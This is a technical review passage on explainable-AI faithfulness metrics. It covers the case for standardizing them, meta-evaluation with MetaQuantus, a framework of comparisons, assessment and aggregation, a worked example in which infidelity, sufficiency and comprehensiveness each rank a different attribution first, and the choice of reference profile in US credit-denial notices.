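A proposal to add an explanation metric could be delayed further. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by skipping the final vote on a draft that does well in the public enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry will then go into the standard's next version. A metric suggested at that stage would therefore have to wait for the second edition.

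## Whether standardization can settle which explanation is faithful

If every toolkit used the same program for each explanation metric, researchers could compare scores across papers, but they might still disagree about which explanation is more faithful. The effect of a common program depends on why the toolkits' scores differed.

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | What a common program does |
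|---|---|---|
| A programming error | BEExAI drops the sign of the observed change for regression models | Removes the disagreement, and one correction fixes the error for everyone |
| A setting that the definition leaves open | Quantus fills patches with black, and InterpretDL fills squares with gray | Ends the disagreement by fixing one setting |
| Two definitions that test different claims | Sufficiency keeps only the selected features, and comprehensiveness removes them | Nothing, because both scores are correct |

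Even for programming errors, a common program has a drawback, because any mistake in it gives everyone the same wrong score and there is no second program to reveal it. An independent check revealed the bug in how PyXAI handled ties. Le and colleagues want toolkit developers to test their programs against one another, which requires several programs. A shared set of test cases with known scores, such as those for the loan model, would catch many errors without requiring everyone to use the same code.

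It can also be hard to tell an error from a setting that the definition leaves open. Yeh and colleagues left the scaling factor β out of their definition of infidelity but used scaling in their experiments. Omitting β from a program might therefore be a mistake or a legitimate choice, and someone has to decide which before correcting it.

### The case for standard evaluation

In the Quantus paper, Hedström and colleagues complain that researchers keep inventing their own tests, settings and preprocessing, and reach different or even opposite results. They fear that one-sided evaluations make it hard to see which explanation methods are best and could damage the field's credibility. But they left the settings in Quantus adjustable, because an evaluation has to suit the application, the data, the model and the people who will use the explanation.

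*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) aims to find out which explanation methods work, by which measure and under which conditions. Earlier studies often relied on small experiments, such as one on handwritten digits, and it was unclear whether their findings applied more widely. A benchmark lets researchers repeat the same test on many datasets and models. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the first release covers only tabular data and that correct explanations are hard to construct for real datasets.

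They also describe how an answer key based on a dataset can mark a correct explanation wrong. Suppose the correct labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are closely correlated with them. A model can then make accurate predictions from C and D alone. An explanation that names C and D describes this model correctly, but the answer key would list A and B and mark it wrong.

Le and colleagues call for standard datasets, benchmarks and metrics so that researchers can reliably compare methods and track the field's progress. They also ask researchers who invent a metric to add it to an existing toolkit. They don't expect one metric to be enough, and advise researchers to use several.

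Seth and Sankarapu make the broadest case for standardization in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*. They argue that without agreed metrics, researchers can't compare results, developers can pick settings that make their own methods score well, and auditors have no basis for rejecting a poor explanation. They expect the last problem to become more pressing because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent. They want metrics that nobody can manipulate by changing the settings.

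Seth and Sankarapu also discuss the objection that universal metrics are unrealistic because medical imaging and financial auditing need different things from an explanation. In response, they propose combining core benchmarks for widely accepted properties, such as fidelity and robustness, with additional metrics for each field.

The hardest problem remains in the hybrid's common core. Researchers broadly accept that explanations should have fidelity, or faithfulness, but the infidelity metric still gave very different scores in different programs. A metric without adjustable settings still depends on settings its designers chose. Fixing them stops an evaluator from picking a flattering option, but it doesn't show that the designers picked a good one.

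### Testing a metric before adopting it

Others want to know whether a metric is reliable before anyone makes it a standard. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a program that tests this by adding noise to the image or the model. Noise too weak to change the prediction should barely affect a metric's scores or its ranking of explanation methods, while noise strong enough to change the prediction should alter the scores. MetaQuantus combines the results into a number from 0 to 1. Of ten metrics tested on ImageNet, Pixel-Flipping did best with 0.70 and Faithfulness Correlation did worst with 0.48. A score of 1 was probably out of reach, because one component is an average p-value, which would be about 0.5 even if weak noise had no systematic effect. Under Faithfulness Correlation, each of three explanation methods kept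 its rank after weak noise only about a third of the time, as often as it would by chance. That is a good reason not to adopt the metric with those settings. But passing the test is not enough, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge. The Complexity metric kept every method's rank after weak noise, although it measures only how spread out the attributions are and does not use the model.

### Three components of a faithfulness metric

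Shanklin and colleagues propose a different way to deal with conflicting metrics. In their view, many metrics disagree because the requirement that an explanation be faithful leaves several choices open. To make these choices visible, they describe each metric by three components:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs that the program compares with the original.
- **Assessment:** the response from the model that counts in the explanation's favor.
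- **Aggregation:** the way the program combines the results of all the comparisons.

They call the combination of these components a faithfulness functional. It takes an explanation, a model and an input and returns one score, which is higher for more faithful explanations. The table shows the components of three metrics.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs changed by randomly drawn perturbations | The attribution predicts the change in output accurately | Mean |
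| Sufficiency | One input with only the selected features | The output stays high | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | One input without the selected features | The output falls | None needed |

To compute infidelity, the program checks predictions derived from the attributions. The other two metrics use the explanation only to choose which features to keep or remove. If the explanation is a feature attribution, the program chooses the features with the highest values, regardless of how much higher they are.

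The components also show which metrics are closely related. Like comprehensiveness, the deletion test by Samek and colleagues gives a better score when the output falls, but it removes more and more features and averages the results instead of removing one set. Faithfulness Correlation is similar to infidelity, but it computes a correlation instead of an average error.

### Three metrics with three winners

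Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in different orders. Their example is a model with four features, which are all present in the input. The model returns the following scores:

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except 1 | 8 |
| All except 2 | 17 |
| All except 3 | 18 |
| All except 4 | 19 |
| Only 1 and 2 | 1 |
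| Only 2 and 3 | 7 |
| Only 3 and 4 | 6 |
| Only 1 and 4 | 5 |

They compare three attributions, A, B and C. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's top two features, and infidelity removes one feature at a time.

| Attribution | Values for features 1–4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
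| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Attribution A predicts exactly these changes, so its infidelity is 0. B is off by 10 for feature 1 and by 1 for each of features 2 and 3, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5.

For sufficiency, we keep only the top two features. B's leave a score of 7, which is 13 below the original, and A's leave a score of 1, which is 19 below. For comprehensiveness, we remove the top two features. Removing C's leaves a score of 1, a fall of 19, while removing A's leaves 6, a fall of 14.

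Each metric therefore ranks a different explanation first. Better code or agreed settings wouldn't change this, because all the calculations are correct and all three metrics already use the same model, input and replacement value.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give different rankings here because the features interact. In the loan model, which has no interactions, they always rank feature sets of equal size in the same order. Removing history lowers the applicant's logit by 4 and removing income lowers it by 3, so history scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only history leaves a logit of 0 and keeping only income leaves −1, so history also scores better on sufficiency.

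Infidelity can disagree with both even in the loan model. Ten times gradient × input correctly ranks history first, but its infidelity with masks is 736. An attribution of 4 for income, 3 for history and −1.5 for missed payments wrongly ranks income first, but its infidelity is only 0.67. With β, the scores become 0 and 0.65, so the correct ranking scores better. Whether two definitions disagree can therefore depend on a setting that is left open.

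The four-feature model is invented, so it shows that reversals are possible but not how common they are. Sarpong and Commey point to tests by Tomsett and colleagues in which several faithfulness metrics were only weakly correlated. In those tests, the method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another. Some of the metrics also depended strongly on their settings, so different definitions may not explain all of the disagreement.

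### Why faithfulness is incompletely specified

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three levels at which people can disagree:

- **Concept:** They disagree about what makes an explanation accurate. One person may require that the model's internal computation run through the features in the explanation. Another may only require that removing those features lower the output.
- **Specification:** They agree that the explanation must match the model's outputs, but disagree about what it claims, which altered inputs the claim covers or how strictly it must hold.
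- **Measurement:** They agree on the quantity but estimate it differently, for example with 10 random perturbations or with 640.

They attribute the disagreement among the eight metrics they studied to how each metric is specified. All eight score explanations using the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so they share a concept of accuracy. The differences aren't measurement errors, because the rewritten metrics preserve the original rankings exactly.

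We can judge whether an explanation is accurate only if we know what it claims, and a feature attribution doesn't specify a claim. An attribution of 4 for history could mean that the logit will fall by 4 if history is set to zero, or only that history matters more than income or belongs on a short list of important features. Even a short list is ambiguous, because it could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it.

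Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a real but incomplete requirement. An explanation must match the model's behavior, but its purpose has to determine what it claims. Once the claim is definite, it is either accurate or not. When metrics conflict, we should therefore ask which one fits the explanation's use, instead of looking for the one correct measure of faithfulness.

The argument from the eight metrics is weaker than the argument from explanations because it depends on the framework, while the ambiguity of attributions does not. The framework admits only metrics that rely on the model's outputs, so they all judge accuracy by those outputs. It excludes tests that retrain the model without the important features. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation could reject all eight metrics. Shanklin and colleagues limit their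 conclusion to the kinds of metrics they studied.

### US credit-denial notices

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit denials, where US law gives some guidance on what an explanation is for. Lenders that deny credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons", a duty that dates to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, and forbids leaving out a principal reason. It doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons. In 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on notices for decisions by complex algorithms, but the duty remains.

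Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a selection procedure, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved profile as a reference.
3. Use a Shapley calculation to divide the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors.
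4. Name the factors with the largest shares in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure always picks the notice that scores best on a version of Faithfulness Correlation. The program replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values, giving most weight to very small and very large groups. For each group, it records how far the predicted risk falls and the share of the notice's factors that belong to the group. The notice's score is the correlation between these two numbers across groups. The proof turns the bank's procedure into a set of choices that a lender would have to justify. Shanklin and colleagues examine two of these choices, the reference profile and the treatment of interactions, and leave the assessment and aggregation for later work.

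The loan model shows how much the choice of reference profile matters. Suppose the bank approves anyone with a logit of at least 0. An applicant who earns $20,000, has 12 years of credit history and has missed one payment scores −2.1, so the bank rejects the application. The table shows how much of the gap each factor accounts for under three possible reference profiles.

| Reference | Income | History | Missed payments |
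|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just pass: $40,000, 13 years, 0.4 missed payments on average | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| All applicants: $40,000, 18 years, 0.5 missed payments on average | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| A very strong profile: $60,000, 25 years, no missed payments | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Credit history is the least important factor when we compare the applicant with people who just passed, but the most important when we use either of the other two references. A notice that gives two reasons would name income and missed payments in the first case, and credit history and income in the other two.

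Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. A notice must explain why the bank denied the application instead of approving it, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favorable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

The law only partly supports this choice. The official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend, but the other compares the applicant with everyone who applied. In the loan example, these two methods would produce different notices. The first better serves the purpose of informing applicants, but the rules don't require it.

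The law gives even less guidance when factors have a joint effect. In the earlier credit example, the Shapley calculation splits the joint effect of a short history and heavy credit use between those two factors, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and recent inquiries instead. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either factor in the notice.

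This seems to favor a test that changes one factor at a time, but that test can miss factors that affect the model's output. Suppose the model adds a penalty of 4 if at least one of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the test gives both factors 0 and the notice omits them. The Shapley calculation gives each of them 2.

Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Dividing joint effects avoids counting them twice, but it can hide a change that would help the applicant. The rules require lenders to disclose the principal reasons but don't define how to rank factors that act together. The analysis therefore narrows the choice of metric but doesn't settle it, even in a heavily regulated setting.

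### Which choices are arbitrary

A standard fixes choices that could have been made otherwise, but only some of these choices are arbitrary.

Some of these choices are conventions, and any option works as long as everyone uses the same one. For example, a program that computes PGI for several numbers of top features can report the total area under the resulting curve or divide that area by the curve's width. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the two scores differ only by a fixed positive factor, so every explanation keeps its rank. In the earlier loan example with noise, the gradient beats gradient × input by the same ratio whether we add the scores for the top one and top two features (2.46 against 0.59) or average them (1.23 against about 0.30). A standards body could choose either method, as long as it chooses one.

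Other choices, such as the reference profile in a credit notice, have better and worse answers for a particular use. If the notice is meant to show applicants what kept them from being approved, a profile near the approval threshold works better than an exceptionally strong one. For a bank that wants to know how its applicants differ from its best customers, the strong profile would be better. A single default for both uses would make their scores look comparable but give one of them a poor answer.

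The most important choices determine what an attribution means. A standard for infidelity treats every attribution as a rate if it always defines the perturbation I as a difference, or as a contribution if it always uses a mask. Similarly, a standard that divides joint effects using Shapley values treats an attribution as a fair share of the output instead of the effect of changing one feature.

A standard can allow more than one meaning. Under Captum's rule, the form of I depends on which kind of attribution the user has. A standard could extend this by requiring authors to state what their attributions mean before they compute a score, and by providing a separate program for each meaning.

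### Comparable scores and convenient defaults

Fixed settings mainly help researchers compare their results and check one another's work. But people may come to treat a convenient default as the definition of faithfulness.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models and fixed the settings in Quantus. They write that the remaining differences reflect "genuine architectural differences rather than arbitrary metric configurations". But the same setting may affect models differently. If black patches disrupt one kind of model more than another, for example, part of the difference in scores will come from the patches. Repeating the comparison with a replacement value other than black would show whether this matters.

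Results from Nishankar and colleagues show why a standard metric should be checked against a second one. Grad-CAM and a related heatmap method scored highest on most models in a conventional test that compares the heatmap with a box around the object. When the researchers used a precise outline of the object instead, they found that the high scores came mostly from the conventional test being too easy. A benchmark with only that test would have ranked these methods best at locating objects.

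OpenXAI's answer key for logistic regression, which gives perfect scores to rate attributions, carries a similar risk. Agarwal and colleagues call these results illustrative, but they write that such findings can help "identify the limitations of existing explanation methods". SHAP's low scores on this test are poor evidence of a limitation, because SHAP isn't meant to measure rates. Anyone designing a new method to do well on the leaderboard would have to give up on measuring contributions, whatever the explanations were for.

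Leaving every choice to the context is also risky, because a developer can usually find some purpose for which a favored method looks best and justify the settings after seeing the scores. In the manipulation tests by Wickstrøm and colleagues, every setting came from common practice, so each one would have been easy to defend. The approach of Shanklin and colleagues guards against this only if evaluators choose and justify the metric before they compute the scores.

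The importance of each risk depends on how the scores will be used. Researchers tracking progress over several years need comparable scores, so an imperfect but stable metric can be useful, as BLEU has been in machine translation. An auditor checking whether a bank's notices give the real reasons for its decisions needs a metric that tests that claim, and a score that tested something else would be of little use even if it were comparable across banks.

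Researchers can get some of both benefits by fixing the code and settings of several metrics and reporting each score separately. Sarpong and Commey also advise against treating any single metric as authoritative and recommend reporting where the metrics disagree. Combining the scores into one ranking, as LATEC does, would discard this information. In the four-feature example, B has the best average rank (1.67, against 2 for C and 2.33 for A), but it ranks first on only one of the three metrics. The separate scores are more useful because they show that A is best for predicting the effect of removing one feature, B for finding two features that preserve as much of the output as possible, and C for finding two whose removal lowers it the most.
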